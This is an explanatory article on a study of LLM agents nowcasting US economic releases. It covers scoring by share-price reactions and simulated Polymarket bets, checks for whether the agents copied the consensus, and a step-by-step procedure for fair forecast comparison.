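(SS of consensus − SS of agent)/(SS of consensus + SS of agent)

The consensus always predicts no change in share prices and scores 0. Suppose an agent's inflation nowcast is above the consensus by twice the typical surprise, so the agent predicts that share prices will fall by 0.22 percent. If they fall by 0.15 percent, the agent scores 0.64. If inflation turns out low and share prices rise by 0.10 percent, it scores −0.82.

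GPT-5 scored +0.004, a tie with the consensus. The other three agents scored below it. A score of +0.004 corresponds to squared errors 0.8 percent smaller than the consensus's, or a relative RMSE of 0.996. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5's last five hourly nowcasts instead of using only the final one, the result was −0.010, also a tie. Averaging puts GPT-5 at a slight disadvantage because some of those nowcasts were up to six hours old.

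Share prices also move for other reasons, which pulls every score towards zero. If surprises explained 20 percent of the squared price changes, even an agent that knew every figure in advance would score about 0.11. A score near zero therefore does not show that an agent's nowcasts were nearly as accurate as the consensus for each indicator.

The agents beat the consensus on several measures of production and housing but did worse on prices and consumer spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and the price index for personal consumption account for 87 percent of the average agent's shortfall. Annual consumer price inflation was 3.3 percent in March 2026. GPT-5's nowcast stayed near 2.7 percent until 8 April, two days before the release, then jumped to about 3 percent after Federal Reserve minutes and a report on petrol stocks came out. The Cleveland Fed's much simpler model uses weekly petrol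 prices directly, which probably explains part of its advantage on inflation.

### Bets, sample size and copying

A second score simulates bets on Polymarket, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events. Every hour, the test stakes $1 on the range that contains the agent's nowcast. If that range costs 25 cents per $1 of payout, a correct bet returns $4, for a profit of $3. On GDP, three of the four agents earned more than the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow, though the New York Fed's nowcast did best. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat every agent.

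These results rest on very few outcomes. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on one GDP figure, and nearly all of them won or lost together. The share-price score covers more outcomes, but only about 50 releases per agent, judging by the number of cases in the paper's copying tests. The main confidence intervals account for uncertainty about how shares react to surprises, but not for chance in which surprises occurred during those few months.

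An agent with web search could also tie with the consensus by copying it. Zhao and colleagues looked for three signs of this:

- Nowcasts moving towards the consensus as the release approached. They did not. The median final gap was 0.42 of a typical surprise, and in a quarter of cases it was at least a full one.
- Daily changes in the agents' nowcasts matching changes in the consensus or the Federal Reserve banks' nowcasts. The median correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.11.
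- Large changes in GPT-5's nowcasts clustering within a day of new nowcasts from the Federal Reserve banks. They did not cluster there.

The tests make direct copying unlikely. But the prompt included an instruction to search for expert consensus, so the agents may have started from published forecasts and adjusted them. The tie is therefore better evidence of how well an agent can do with economists' forecasts available than of how well it would do without them.

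In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested other designs using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent scored −0.080, or −0.055 with a financial-analysis tool. A team made up of a coordinator, a researcher and an independent checker scored +0.020.

The team improved on the single agent mainly by predicting smaller surprises, a form of shrinkage. Actual surprises averaged 0.62 of their typical historical size. The single agent predicted surprises averaging 0.97 and got the direction right 38 percent of the time, while the team predicted 0.26 and was right 54 percent of the time.

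A simple calculation suggests caution about the team's lead over the consensus. If all actual surprises have size a, all predicted ones have size p, and the direction is right with probability q, the agent has a smaller squared error than the consensus only if

p < 2a × (2q − 1)

With a = 0.62 and q = 0.54, p has to be below 0.10. At its actual p of 0.26, the team would need to be right roughly 60 percent of the time. Its positive score therefore depended on being right about larger surprises or about the indicators that move share prices most. Two months contain only about 30 releases, so that could easily be luck.

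### How to run a fair comparison

Testing only on data published after a model's training cutoff is the cleanest approach, but small gains take a long time to confirm. Suppose the errors of the model and the benchmark are normal and independent from month to month. If the model's true relative RMSE is 0.971, its errors have a correlation of about 0.97 with the benchmark's, and a Diebold–Mariano test needs about 270 months to reach significance at the 5 percent level. If the true ratio is 0.747, as for payrolls, the test needs only about 27 months. Confirming small gains therefore requires a historical test with a model trained only on past vintages.

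A forecaster can use the following procedure:

1. Before running any model, write down the targets, transformations, horizons and the data release that will count as the actual.
2. For each pretrained model, record the exact version and its training cutoff. Score it only on later outcomes, or use a model retrained on past vintages.
3. For a language-model agent, save each forecast with its time before the official release, and note whether it could look up other forecasts.
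4. Give every model the same vintage, including the same incomplete latest months.
5. Include an autoregression with several lags, the historical mean, a tuned ridge or factor regression, and an equal-weight average of the simple forecasts. Add a survey or a central bank nowcast where one exists.
6. Report relative RMSEs for each series, including the worst, and separate recessions from expansions.
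7. Count releases, not hourly forecasts, when judging whether a gain could be luck.
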